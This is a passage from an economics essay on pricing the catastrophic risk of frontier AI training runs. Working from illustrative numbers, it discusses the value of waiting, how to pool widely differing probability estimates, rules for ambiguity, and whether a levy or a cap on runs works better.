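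The yearly risks are invented, as Jones says, but they allow a comparison of the two mistakes. With log utility, people who stop at once when the true risk is 1% lose about 10% of the welfare they could have had. People who carry on for 40 years when the true risk is 2% lose about 25%. With bounded well-being, the losses are roughly 1.4% and 3%. Stopping by mistake still loses less welfare than carrying on by mistake, but only by a factor of a little more than two when the risk estimate is off by a factor of two.

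In a second version, people face the risk once, when they adopt the technology. If well-being is again bounded, they would accept a risk of up to 4.9% in exchange for 10% growth. Infinite consumption raises this limit only to 7.1%. But if the AI also cuts the ordinary death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, the acceptable risk with 10% growth rises to 29%. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units", whereas extra consumption matters less the more people already have.

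Counting the value of longer lives could also undo the asymmetry in the illustrative example. Halving a 1% annual death rate among 340 million Americans would save about 1.7 million lives a year, worth some $20 trillion at $12 million each. Delaying this by 14 months would cost about as much as the $23.6 trillion loss from undercharging, but the levy would be responsible for all of that only if it caused the whole delay. Officials should count only the cures that a run brings forward if they count only the risk that it adds.

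In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues against delay, noting that about 170,000 people die every day. Suppose superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could raise people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. Launching it would then lengthen the average life unless it had more than about a 97% chance of killing everyone. If it added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33%.

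This calculation compares launching now with never launching, but a levy is more likely to delay runs than to prevent them forever. When Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time, a wait, typically of less than ten years, is often better than launching at once. The calculation also counts only people alive today, a stance Bostrom declined to defend as correct when replying to readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong.

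### The value of waiting

The calculations above mostly assume that the government sets the rate once. If it can revise the rate, the two mistakes also differ in whether they can be corrected. A government that finds it has charged too much can cut the levy, and developers can then carry out the runs they postponed. If it charges too little and humans go extinct, nobody can correct the mistake.

Economists call this difference the value of waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on how businesses adopt AI, states the usual rule that a firm should generally want more than a positive expected return before it makes an investment that it cannot undo and that may not pay off as expected. Waiting lets the firm see how things turn out before choosing.

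The value of waiting depends on the stakes. Costello and Kolstad tell a fable about a country with a gold deposit that would yield a profit of 50 billion but has a 1% chance of doing 51 billion of damage. Mining at once is worth 49.49 billion on average. If the country could first find out for certain, and for free, whether the damage would occur, it would mine only in the safe case and expect 49.5 billion, so the information is worth only 0.01 billion. If the possible damage were 5,100 billion, mining at once would lose 1 billion on average, but finding out first would still be worth 49.5 billion. AI catastrophe is closer to the second case, provided that we would learn something by waiting.

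Mistakes in setting a levy are better compared by how many later choices they remove than by whether their harm is irreversible. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. A patient's death while a levy delays a cure is irreversible, as extinction is, but extinction removes all later choices.

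In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) work out what waiting implies for a whole economy. Each sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to be harmful. If a disaster strikes, some sectors cannot switch back, and the damage is proportional to the technology's capability. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so adoption should start slowly and speed up later. Many of the disasters they consider, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, would fall short of a catastrophe.

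In their numerical example, the chance that the technology is harmful starts at 20%, a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive, and half the sectors that had adopted the technology could not go back. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%. The faster-growing technology should spread more slowly because its eventual damage would be larger, and because a few years' delay matters less compared with the long run of benefits.

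They also derive the levy that would produce this path, which a firm pays for using the technology before any disaster:

*levy = μλη(δ − γ)Q / (ρ − g)*

Here *μ* is the current probability that the technology is harmful, *λ* the yearly rate at which disaster would then arrive, and *η* the chance that the sector cannot switch back. *Q* is the technology's quality, *δ* the yearly damage per unit of quality, and *γ* the part of that damage the firm bears. Dividing by the discount rate *ρ* minus the growth rate *g* adds up the damage over all future years. The levy falls as harm comes to seem less likely and rises as the technology becomes more powerful. With the 3.8% growth rate, these effects nearly cancel at first, so the levy initially falls by only 0.2% a year.

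### When use is what teaches

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the technology's harms at the same speed however little they use it. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and shows that the case for delay depends on it. If people discover harms only through use, slow adoption also slows learning.

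An example of Gans's model with invented figures shows how much the prospect of learning matters. Using AI everywhere brings $100 billion of benefits in each of two periods, but there is a 26% chance that it is harmful and also does $400 billion of damage per period. The expected damage is $104 billion per period, so without any prospect of learning nobody should use it. But suppose full use in the first period would reveal the truth, and people could then stop if AI proved harmful. They would lose $4 billion on average in the first period and have a 74% chance of gaining $100 billion in the second. If the second period counts for 90% as much as the first, trying AI everywhere at once is worth about $63 billion.

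If people can't stop using AI once they have started, full use loses $7.6 billion instead. The best choice is then to use AI at a little under half of full scale, which gives a roughly even chance of exposing any harm and is worth about $12 billion. A laboratory test with the same chance of exposing harm would be worth nearly $30 billion if no one used AI in the first period.

Gans's strongest argument for speed therefore applies to harms that people can survive and undo, such as deepfakes or cheating in schools. It fits extinction much less well, because people would learn the lesson too late to use it. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), a newspaper-style commentary, considers something closer to a middle case. It argues that AI's consequences will probably be hard to reverse, so society should run more small experiments rather than pause. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro,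 Rebelo and Teles, 2026) likewise finds limited testing valuable when uncertainty is high and a developer can withdraw the system. It cites Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026, which was meant to reveal risks before a wider release.

Both kinds of learning may be necessary. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for side effects that appear only after people have used a technology widely for some time. They favour capping how fast developers scale up. They also think the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems looks premature in hindsight, because stronger systems have done no significant harm and have taught people a great deal.

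That record is weak evidence of safety when disasters are rare. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, three years without a disaster lower the probability that the technology is harmful only from 20% to a little under 18%. A levy on frontier training runs also leaves people free to use and study existing models, so it prevents less learning than a levy on use would. But it does limit what people can learn about dangers that only stronger models have.

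Delay can also allow more safety research, though nobody knows how much. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory that divides its computing power between customers, stronger models and safety. At full speed, the chance of an irreversible loss of control over AI is 75%, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the laboratory does safety research first and then follows its original development path, the chance falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years' services. This result depends on safety research being reasonably productive. Slowing down without doing more safety research could increase the danger, because the models already in use would have more time to cause a disaster before better ones replaced them. A levy that only delays training runs may therefore reduce risk less than one would expect from its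 rate.

### Whether to start high

Weisbach (2012), in *Should Environmental Taxes Be Precautionary?*, argues against adding a safety margin to Pigouvian taxes in general, even if undercharging is the worse mistake and people will know more later. He argues that the government should charge the expected harm given what it knows now, and neither raise nor lower the rate because the harm may be irreversible or because it expects to learn more. Firms that face such a tax will choose the right time to act by themselves.

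In an illustrative case, a training run is worth $5 billion to its developer, and this year's levy is $4 billion. Next year, new evidence will either remove the levy or raise it to $8 billion, with equal probability. If the developer goes ahead now, it earns $1 billion. If it waits, it earns $5 billion if the levy is removed and drops the run if the levy rises, for an average of $2.5 billion. The developer therefore waits, even without an extra charge for going ahead now.

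The welfare-loss formula supports the same rule. If the true harm in the illustrative example is equally likely to be $2 billion or $6 billion, a levy of $4 billion loses $20 billion either way. A cautious levy of $6 billion loses nothing if the harm is $6 billion and $80 billion if it is $2 billion, an average of $40 billion. Expected harm already includes the worst outcomes, weighted by their probability, so adding a safety margin would count them twice. Acemoglu and Lensman's levy also has no safety margin. It equals the expected damage to others, which leads to slow adoption.

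Weisbach's rule may fail if the tax itself changes what people learn, as it does when they learn about AI by using it. A firm that tries out a new system then produces knowledge that benefits everyone, so the levy should be somewhat lower. If a high levy instead pushed firms into safety research that others could copy, that would be a reason to set it higher. The rule also assumes that firms are free to wait. A developer that expects a rival to take its market within months will not delay a training run for a year, whatever the levy may be by then.

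Charging expected harm also works well only if the government revises the rate. In a climate model by Karp and Zhang, a regulator who starts out much too optimistic about the damage learns quickly enough to keep pollution near the best path. But climate damage builds up over decades, so the regulator can observe it as it grows. A single AI catastrophe would not give a similar series of warnings, although smaller accidents might.

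Politics may prevent a wrong rate from being corrected even when the evidence is good. A writer at Econlib (2013) warned that a carbon tax would be hard to end, even if later information showed that it should be, because producers of alternative energy would lobby to keep it. With an AI levy, the pressure could easily go the other way, since the developers who pay it are rich and would lobby against any increase. If the rate adjusted by formula, both sides would have less to lobby over.

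## Combining estimates that differ a hundredfold

A government that wants to charge for expected harm has to turn several conflicting probabilities into one levy. In the example, the three estimates put the expected harm from a frontier run at $40 million, $4 billion and $400 billion. If an official considers them equally likely to be right, the expected harm is their arithmetic mean, about $135 billion. Their median and their geometric mean (the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together) are both $4 billion. No run in the example is worth more than $9.9 billion to its developer, so a levy of $135 billion stops every run, while a levy of $4 billion allows 60.

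### Why the highest estimate dominates

Because expected harm is proportional to probability, an official who gives each estimate a one-third chance of being right should charge the arithmetic mean. The welfare losses calculated earlier for this example confirm this. Averaged over the three cases, a levy of $4 billion loses about $7.9 trillion, nearly all of it in the case where the harm is $400 billion. A levy of $135 billion loses about $225 billion, because it stops runs that would be worthwhile in the other two cases.

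The highest estimate accounts for 99% of the mean. Doubling it adds $133 billion to the levy, while doubling the lowest adds $13 million. Without the highest estimate, the levy would be about $2 billion.

Equal weights are hard to defend if one estimate rests on better evidence than another. But even a small weight on the highest estimate raises the levy substantially. If the official gives it 1% and divides the rest equally between the other two, the levy is $6 billion and developers carry out 40 runs. At about 2%, the levy reaches $10 billion and they carry out none, so an official who allows even a few runs must be about 98% sure that the highest estimate is wrong.

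Something similar happens if the official has one broad range in mind instead of three separate estimates. Suppose the probability added by a run follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a median of one in a million and a 90% chance of lying between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000. The mean is then about 50 times the median, and the illustrative levy is about $200 billion. A wider range with the same median would give an even higher levy.

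### Averaging odds instead

Statisticians call the arithmetic mean of several probabilities a *linear pool*. The main alternative is a *logarithmic pool*. To form one, an analyst converts each probability to odds (the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not), takes the geometric mean of the odds, and converts the result back to a probability. For probabilities as small as one in a million, odds and probabilities are nearly equal, so a logarithmic pool of the three illustrative estimates also gives a levy of $4 billion.

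The two methods also give very different results on real forecasts. In the adversarial collaboration, the final medians were 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the concerned participants. The linear pool of these is 10%, and the logarithmic pool is 1.7%. If the sceptics' median had been a hundredth of that figure, the linear pool would still be 10%, but the logarithmic pool would be only 0.17%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) suggests that this sensitivity to low probabilities may be why logarithmic pools typically do better than linear ones on real data. A forecaster who gives a very low probability may well know something, and how low it is barely affects a linear pool.

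Logarithmic pools also handle new evidence more consistently than linear pools. Suppose one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and another at 1%, and both then learn of an incident that is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. A tax office could pool the forecasts and then adjust the result for the incident, or let each expert adjust first and then pool. A logarithmic pool gives 9.1% either way, while a linear pool gives 14.9% if the office pools first and 14.0% if the experts adjust first. Statisticians call this consistency external Bayesianity, and according to *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), the logarithmic pool is the most natural method that has it.

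Logarithmic pools, though, fail a different test that matters more for a levy, because the total risk they give depends on whether disasters are pooled separately or together. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI-made pandemic at 1% and the chance of losing control over AI at 0.01%. Another expert gives the same figures the other way round, and the two disasters cannot both happen. The experts agree that the total risk is 1.01%, but the logarithmic pool is about 0.1% for each disaster, or 0.2% in total. A tax office that asked about the disasters separately would charge a fifth of what it would charge if it asked about the total. With a linear pool, it would charge the same either way.

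The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* begins its argument with this kind of failure. When a reader suggests rescaling the pooled figures so that they add up, the author replies that the answer to one question would then depend on which other questions the experts were asked. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) cites a proof that no formula can pass both tests. It also mentions critics who think the tests are too strict, since a pooled probability is not any one person's belief and need not behave like one.

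But the failure can lead to bad decisions. For example, both experts would want a precaution that prevents both disasters and is worth its cost if the total risk is above 0.5%, but an official who relies on the logarithmic pool would turn it down. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2024) gives the general result, which is due to the economist Philippe Mongin. If the members of a group have the same values, only a linear pool guarantees that the group never overrides a preference they all share.

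A single extreme answer can distort either pool. A logarithmic pool falls to zero if one person answers zero, as seven participants in the forecasting tournament did for extinction. One high answer can dominate a linear pool. A reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* imagines ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say 1 in 100 million and one says 1 in 10, so the linear pool is about 1 in 100, high enough to make tickets worth buying. Another reader responds with a case in which the high answer is the best informed. Ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine guess 1 in 100 million from the length of the sequence. The tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the Covid-19 virus, and says 1 in 10.

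The numbers are the same in both cases, so an official has to judge the reasons behind each estimate before deciding how much weight to give it. There is still a case for then taking the arithmetic mean, because a levy is meant to equal expected harm, which depends on the probability itself. The logarithmic pool's good results in forecasting contests don't remove that case. Contests often score forecasters on the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, and *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* explains that the logarithmic pool is the method that matches this score.

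### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

Expected values can also become infinite. Weitzman's dismal theorem, from *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), shows that under certain assumptions people should give up almost everything they have to guard against a climate catastrophe.

The argument starts from economists' assumption that an extra dollar is worth more to poorer people. In the usual formula, its value is *C*^(−*η*), where *C* is consumption and *η* is a positive number that measures aversion to risk. As consumption approaches zero, this value rises without limit.

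The second step is that past data provide little evidence about temperatures far outside human experience. Weitzman combined 22 studies of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, giving each equal weight, and allowed for gases that warming would release from thawing soils. As a very crude estimate, he assumed a 5% chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the world by more than 10°C, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He argues that this kind of uncertainty gives the probability distribution a *fat tail*, meaning that the probability of more extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially.

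To decide how much to sacrifice today, an economist multiplies the value of a dollar in each possible future by the probability of that future and adds up the results. Suppose, for illustration, that *η* = 1 and each further tenfold fall in consumption is half as likely as the one before. A dollar becomes ten times as valuable at each step, so each step adds five times as much to the total as the last, and the total is infinite. With a fat tail, the total is infinite for any *η* above some positive level. Weitzman avoids the infinity by limiting how much people would pay to prevent the end of civilisation, much as the value of a statistical life limits what they pay to avoid a risk of death. The recommended policy then depends heavily on that limit.

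Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepts that the choice of probability distribution matters but finds that the theorem holds only in limited conditions, which include strong risk aversion as well as fat tails. Pindyck (2011), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, argues that it makes little sense to let the value of an extra dollar rise without limit. If that value is bounded, its expected value is finite even with a fat tail, and the analysis no longer implies that people should sacrifice nearly all their income to reduce the risk. Weitzman (2011) says he is far more committed to his basic ideas than to the technical details.

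The critics' point about infinity applies to a risk levy because a probability cannot exceed 1 and the illustrative loss is $4 quadrillion, so the levy has an upper limit. But Weitzman's warning about ignoring the tail still holds, because an analyst who dropped the highest of the three illustrative estimates as an outlier would remove nearly all of the expected harm.

### Rules for ambiguity

Taking the arithmetic mean of the estimates treats doubt about which one is right like the known odds of a dice roll. Economists call this doubt *ambiguity*, and some think a government may reasonably be more cautious about it than about risk with known odds.

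Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, uses a die to separate ignorance from randomness. One side has a star, two are blank, and nobody has seen the other three. *Belief* in a star, the part the evidence supports, is 1/6. *Plausibility*, the part the evidence does not rule out, is 4/6. Someone who had to name a probability might estimate 1/3 from the three visible sides. If a star did $600 of harm, these figures would give levies of $100, $400 and $200 per roll.

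Lohn points out that a forecaster who says 25% may have plenty of evidence or hardly any. The sceptics and the concerned group could agree on the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it. Asking experts about both would help an official decide how to weight their answers, but it would not produce a single rate, and it creates new problems in combining the answers. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined belief in a catastrophe is 32%. If the remainders instead represent certainty that no catastrophe will happen, it is 3% or 4%, depending on the formula.

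The most cautious rule for ambiguity is *maxmin*. The official finds each policy's worst result under any of the estimates, then chooses the policy whose worst result is best. In the illustrative example, maxmin stops every run, because any run would do more harm than good if the highest estimate were right. The official does not weight the estimates, so the choice depends on which ones the official agrees to consider.

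Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a related rule, under which a group sells a bet only at a price that all its members accept. When the public takes payment for bearing the risk of a run, it is in effect selling a bet on a catastrophe, so the illustrative levy would have to be $400 billion. If the public instead had to pay the developer not to carry out the run, it could offer at most $40 million under the same rule. They also describe a weaker rule that rules out an option only if the same alternative is better on every estimate. In the example, this excludes only the hundredth run, which is worth nothing to its developer.

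*Smooth ambiguity aversion*, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed in 2005, is a compromise between maxmin and the arithmetic mean. The official evaluates a policy under each estimate and averages the results, giving extra weight to the bad ones. In the illustrative case where the highest estimate has a weight of 1%, the levy is $6 billion. Counting each dollar lost under that estimate as $1.70 raises the levy to about $8.7 billion and reduces the number of runs from 40 to about 13. If the estimates have equal weights, the levy already stops every run, so ambiguity aversion makes no practical difference.

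Published climate models differ on how much this kind of caution matters. *Ambiguous Tipping Points* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2016) finds that it raises the optimal carbon tax only slightly. *Scientific Ambiguity and Climate Policy* (Millner, Dietz and Heal, 2013) finds that it can make cutting emissions much more valuable in some plausible cases.

*Minimax regret* compares each policy with the one that would have been best in hindsight. The official chooses the policy whose largest possible welfare loss, or regret, is smallest. In the illustrative example, let *n* be the number of runs and measure everything in billions of dollars. If the true harm is $40 million per run, 99.6 runs would have been best, and stopping at *n* loses 0.05(99.6 − *n*)². If the true harm is $400 billion, no runs would have been best, and *n* runs lose 390*n* + 0.05*n*², which is the harm they do minus what they are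 worth. More runs make the first loss smaller and the second larger, so the largest loss is smallest where the two are equal:

*0.05(99.6 − n)² = 390n + 0.05n²*

The squared terms cancel, leaving roughly 496 = 400*n*, so *n* is about 1.2 runs. A levy near $9.9 billion would lead developers to stop at that number. The regret would be about $484 billion if either extreme estimate were right and $173 billion if the middle one were, so the middle estimate does not affect the result.

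The table shows how the illustrative levy changes if the highest estimate is ten times lower or ten times higher. Any levy of $10 billion or more stops every run.

| Rule | Highest estimate $40 billion | Highest estimate $400 billion | Highest estimate $4 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | $14.7 billion | $135 billion | $1.3 trillion |
| Median | $4 billion | $4 billion | $4 billion |
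| Geometric mean | $1.9 billion | $4 billion | $8.6 billion |
| Maxmin | $40 billion | $400 billion | $4 trillion |
| Minimax regret | $8.8 billion | $9.9 billion | $9.99 billion |

Minimax regret doesn't require any weights, and it always allows a little activity. But options nobody would choose can affect the result. If a law already limited developers to 60 runs, the rule would allow about 1.0 runs instead of 1.2, although both numbers are far below 60.

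### Whose beliefs should count

Economists usually approve of a deal if everyone expects to gain from it. That approval is less convincing when people expect to gain for incompatible reasons. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine two people who want to see the same film but don't know whether it is a nature documentary or a heist film. One likes documentaries, the other likes heist films, and each is 75% sure that the film is the kind they like. Both want to go, but if they averaged their beliefs, each would expect to do better by staying at home.

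A race between AI developers can have the same structure. Suppose two firms each spend $6 billion competing for a market worth $10 billion, and each gives itself a 70% chance of winning. Each expects to gain $1 billion, but only one can win, so together they will lose $2 billion whichever one wins. *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (2014), by Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, classifies an outcome as inefficient if it is inefficient under every weighted average of the participants' beliefs. The race is inefficient by this test, so an official can object to it without knowing which firm is more likely to win.

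Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) propose a similar test in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. A deal counts as an improvement only if everyone involved prefers it and they would all gain under some single belief. The race fails this test too, because each firm needs at least a 60% chance of winning to break even, and no single belief can give both firms that chance.

These tests are much less useful for setting the rate of a risk levy. In the illustrative example, a run worth $5 billion to its developer is well worth doing under the lowest estimate and disastrous under the highest, so different weighted averages of the estimates can support either allowing or forbidding it. The tests are also designed mainly for people who choose to make a deal, and most of the people a frontier run might kill have not agreed to one.

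If the levy is a price for exposing the public to danger, it should arguably reflect the public's own beliefs about how large the danger is. But most people know less about AI than the experts do, and a frightened public could stop a harmless technology. Companies and campaigners would also have a strong incentive to influence what people believe. A government could instead leave the estimates to experts and let elected representatives decide how much risk to accept. The choice of experts would then be politically important, because giving the highest illustrative estimate a 2% weight is enough to stop every run.

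### Whether to use the probabilities at all

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base policy on these estimates, even after combining them. A forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, as car insurers do, or to a reliable theory. For asteroids, scientists can use both, because they know how often small ones hit the Earth and can calculate how often large ones should. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither, so they have to rely on their own judgement, and if they share a bias, averaging their answers will not remove it.

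A forecaster's record on other questions is little help, because it hardly shows whether the forecaster exaggerates small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Using the logarithmic score, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to tell which is better. By their formula, a minimum ten times lower requires ten thousand times as many forecasts. A minimum of one in a million, the middle probability in the illustrative example, would require about a trillion trillion.

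They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who already worry about AI are more likely to take up AI safety research or forecasting, and the logarithmic score penalises forecasters heavily for giving too low a probability to a disaster that then happens. If all three illustrative estimates are ten times too high, the mean falls to $13 billion, and a levy of that size still stops every run. If they are a hundred times too high, the levy falls to $1.3 billion, and developers carry out about 86 runs.

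Broughel, in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Rules for Robots*, warns against "Pascal's mugging", the argument that any cost is worth bearing if it reduces even the most remote chance of human extinction. The arithmetic mean is open to this abuse. Suppose someone claims that each run in the illustrative example has a 1 in 10 chance of killing everyone in the United States. Even if the official gives this claim only a 1 in 40,000 chance of being right, including it in the mean adds $10 billion to the levy, enough to stop every run. Broughel would instead require evidence that the problem exists and that the proposed solution works. He accepts strict precautions against dangers that are fairly likely, devastating and irreversible.

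This is a good reason to give almost no weight to alarming claims made without evidence. It is a weaker reason to ignore the surveys, because even the tournament superforecasters' median of about 2% is not a remote chance. The risk added by a single run could be remote, however.

Supporters of a levy can reply that charging nothing also implies an estimate of the harm. Without a levy, the developers in the illustrative example carry out even runs worth almost nothing to them, which is right only if the expected harm per run is close to zero. If the published probabilities are too unreliable to support a levy, they cannot show that the harm is that low either. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay makes a similar objection to their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is also a judgement about uncertain risks.

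The reply shows that charging nothing is not a neutral choice, but it doesn't justify any particular rate or answer Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about legitimacy. They hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that those who want restrictions must justify their estimates. Governments already ignore many imaginable dangers, such as an alien invasion, without calculating a probability for each.

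A government can reasonably put the burden of proof on supporters of a levy, but the cost of doing so depends on the true risk. If the lowest illustrative estimate is right, having no levy costs only about $8 million in total. If the highest is right, each run that goes ahead while the government waits for proof causes society an expected net loss of at least $390 billion.

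## A price or a cap

Instead of charging for frontier runs, a government can cap their number, with or without permits that firms can trade. In the illustrative example, where each run does $4 billion of expected harm, a levy of $4 billion and a cap of 60 runs would have the same effect if officials knew exactly what each run was worth to its developer, but they don't. A levy fixes the price of a run and lets the number of runs vary, while a cap fixes the number and lets the value of the last permitted run vary.

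### Weitzman's comparison

Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) works out whether a price or a cap comes closer to the best result. Suppose, in the illustrative example, that all runs turn out to be worth either $1 billion more or $1 billion less than officials expected, with equal probability. Under a levy of $4 billion, developers carry out 70 runs in the first case and 50 in the second. Both numbers are right, because developers stop at the run whose value equals the harm it does. A cap of 60 forbids ten worthwhile runs in the first case and allows ten wasteful ones in the second, losing $5 billion either way.

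Now suppose that the harm per run rises with the number of runs. The sixtieth still does $4 billion of harm, but each further run does $0.5 billion more than the one before. The best number is then about 62 if runs are more valuable than expected and about 58 if they are less so. A cap of 60 is close to both and loses only $0.8 billion. The levy still leads to 70 runs or 50, and loses almost $21 billion.

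Weitzman's formula gives the difference between the two instruments:

*advantage of price over cap = σ²(B″ + C″) / 2C″²*

The formula applies to something the government wants more of, in this case restraint, measured by the number of runs developers give up. *C″* is the slope of the marginal cost of restraint. Developers give up their least valuable runs first, so in the example each further run costs them $0.1 billion more to give up than the last. *B″* is the slope of the marginal benefit of restraint. It is zero if every run does the same harm, and negative if each further run given up avoids less harm than the last. *σ²* is the variance of the marginal cost, which is the average squared error in officials' estimate of what a run is worth. An error of $1 billion in either direction gives a variance of 1.

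With *C″* = 0.1 and *B″* = 0, the advantage is 0.1 / 0.02, so the levy is better by $5 billion. With *B″* = −0.5, the advantage is −0.4 / 0.02, so the cap is better by $20 billion. A larger variance increases the size of the advantage but doesn't change which policy is better. If officials could be wrong by $2 billion, both figures would be four times as large.

A cap can do better than a price even if risk never jumps suddenly. In the illustrative example, it does so when each run causes over $0.1 billion more harm than the last. At that rate, harm rises only from $3 billion for the fiftieth run to $5 billion for the seventieth.

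The number of developers also matters. Suppose harm rises by $0.5 billion a run, but the runs belong to five similar developers whose surprises are unrelated, and the cap gives each a fixed quota. By Weitzman's formula for several producers, the cap's $20 billion advantage disappears, because the surprises partly cancel out in the total and a levy lets the developers with the most valuable runs do more of them. These effects probably help a levy less in AI than in most industries, since frontier developers buy similar chips and sell to similar customers, so a surprise for one often affects the others too. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman 2019) finds that competing governments can each use the original formula to choose an instrument, but again only if their uncertainties are independent.

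### When doubt about harm matters

The formula contains no term for uncertainty about the harm itself. As calculated earlier for the illustrative example, a levy of $4 billion loses $20 billion if harm is equally likely to be $2 billion or $6 billion per run. If the value of runs is also uncertain but unrelated to the harm, the levy still loses $20 billion and a cap of 60 runs loses $25 billion, so the levy is better by $5 billion. Both do much worse than they would if officials knew the harm. Neither instrument corrects a wrong estimate of harm, because developers respond to what a run is worth to them and what they must pay.

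In Weitzman's formula, doubt about the danger is not by itself a reason to prefer either a price or a cap. This is the most important result for a risk levy, and it contradicts the common assumption that a danger nobody can measure calls for a cap.

It becomes a reason if harm and value are correlated. *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice* (Stavins, 1996) examines this case, which economists had largely neglected for two decades. If runs tend to be more dangerous when they are more valuable, developers facing a levy carry out more runs when they should carry out fewer. The table gives the average welfare loss in the illustrative example when every run is worth $1 billion more or less than expected.

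| Harm per run | Loss with a $4 billion levy | Loss with a cap of 60 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Always $4 billion | None | $5 billion |
| $2 billion or $6 billion, unrelated to value | $20 billion | $25 billion |
| $6 billion when runs are more valuable, $2 billion when less | $20 billion | $5 billion |
| $2 billion when runs are more valuable, $6 billion when less | $20 billion | $45 billion |

If the harm from each run does not depend on the number of runs, a cap works better than a price when the expected harm from a run rises by more than 50 cents for each extra dollar the run is worth. AI may well meet this condition, since a discovery that made models much more capable would raise their commercial value and probably their danger too. But danger could also fall as value rises, for instance if customers paid more for systems that were easier to control.

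Uncertainty about harm can also affect the choice between a levy and a cap through the slope, which is how much the harm per run rises with each additional run. Suppose, again for illustration, that each run does 1% more harm than the one before. The slope then exceeds $0.1 billion a run only once a run does more than $10 billion of harm, and no run is worth that much harm. So a levy beats a cap whenever any runs should go ahead, and an official who thinks the slope is steep enough to justify a cap should want no runs.

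Newell and Pizer (1998), in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, find the same link in climate policy. Under their best estimates, the marginal benefit curve for cutting emissions would have to be 680 times steeper for a cap to do as well as a tax over 20 years. If it were that steep, the best policy would be to end carbon dioxide emissions immediately. They conclude that anyone who wants only modest cuts should prefer a tax, whatever they believe about the damage.

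The climate result depends on the existing stock being large relative to each year's addition, which may not be true of AI. The carbon already in the air was 34 times a year's emissions, so one year's emissions barely changed the harm done by the next tonne. Newell and Pizer warn that their general conclusion may fail if the stock is less than about 20 times the yearly addition. If the computation used for frontier training quadrupled every year, the total from all earlier years would be only a third of the current year's. Harm per run could then change a great deal within a year, which would favour a cap.

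The formula also fails when estimates range so widely that the best number of runs may be zero, because it assumes fairly small errors around a level of activity that officials want to allow. An official who gives the highest illustrative estimate more than about a 2% weight would set a levy high enough to stop every run, as a ban would. The two would differ only if a run turned out to be worth more to its developer than the levy, so the choice between a price and a cap hardly matters for this official.

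### Thresholds that nobody can locate

A cap looks most attractive if risk jumps at some threshold. Weitzman gives the example of a river that becomes unfit for swimming at a certain level of pollution. Another is a rescue operation that needs a definite number of flights. If the government offered a price for each flight, it might get too few, which would be disastrous, or more than it needed, which would be useless, so it should order the flights directly.

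Pizer (2003), in *Climate Change Catastrophes*, tested this intuition in a model of the climate and the economy. In one version, warming does little harm below 3°C and destroys the economy above 4°C. Either a tax or a cap on emissions produced a gain of more than $34 trillion. The cap did better, as expected, but only by about $600 billion, or less than 2%. Across all the versions Pizer tried, the best cap never beat the best tax by more than 10%. Almost all of the benefit came from having a strict policy of either kind.

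A cap on emissions does not guarantee a particular temperature, because nobody knows exactly how much carbon dioxide will stay in the air or how much warming it will cause. To be reasonably sure of staying below a temperature threshold, the government has to set the cap lower than will usually prove necessary, just as it would have to set a high tax. A cap on AI training has the same problem, because it would limit an input, such as the number of runs or the amount of computation. The link from that input to catastrophe is much less certain than the link from carbon to warming.

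Pizer also assumed that everyone knew where the threshold was, which favours a cap. If people don't know, expected damage rises gradually, because each further step has only some chance of crossing it. Suppose that one of the first 100 frontier runs will cross a threshold and add 1 in 10,000 to the probability of catastrophe, an expected harm of $400 billion. If officials knew it was the sixty-first, they should cap the number of runs at 60. If it is equally likely to be any of the 100, each run has a 1% chance of crossing the threshold and an expected harm of $4 billion. The marginal damage curve then has a slope of zero, and Weitzman's formula favours a levy.

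### Rising schedules and hybrids

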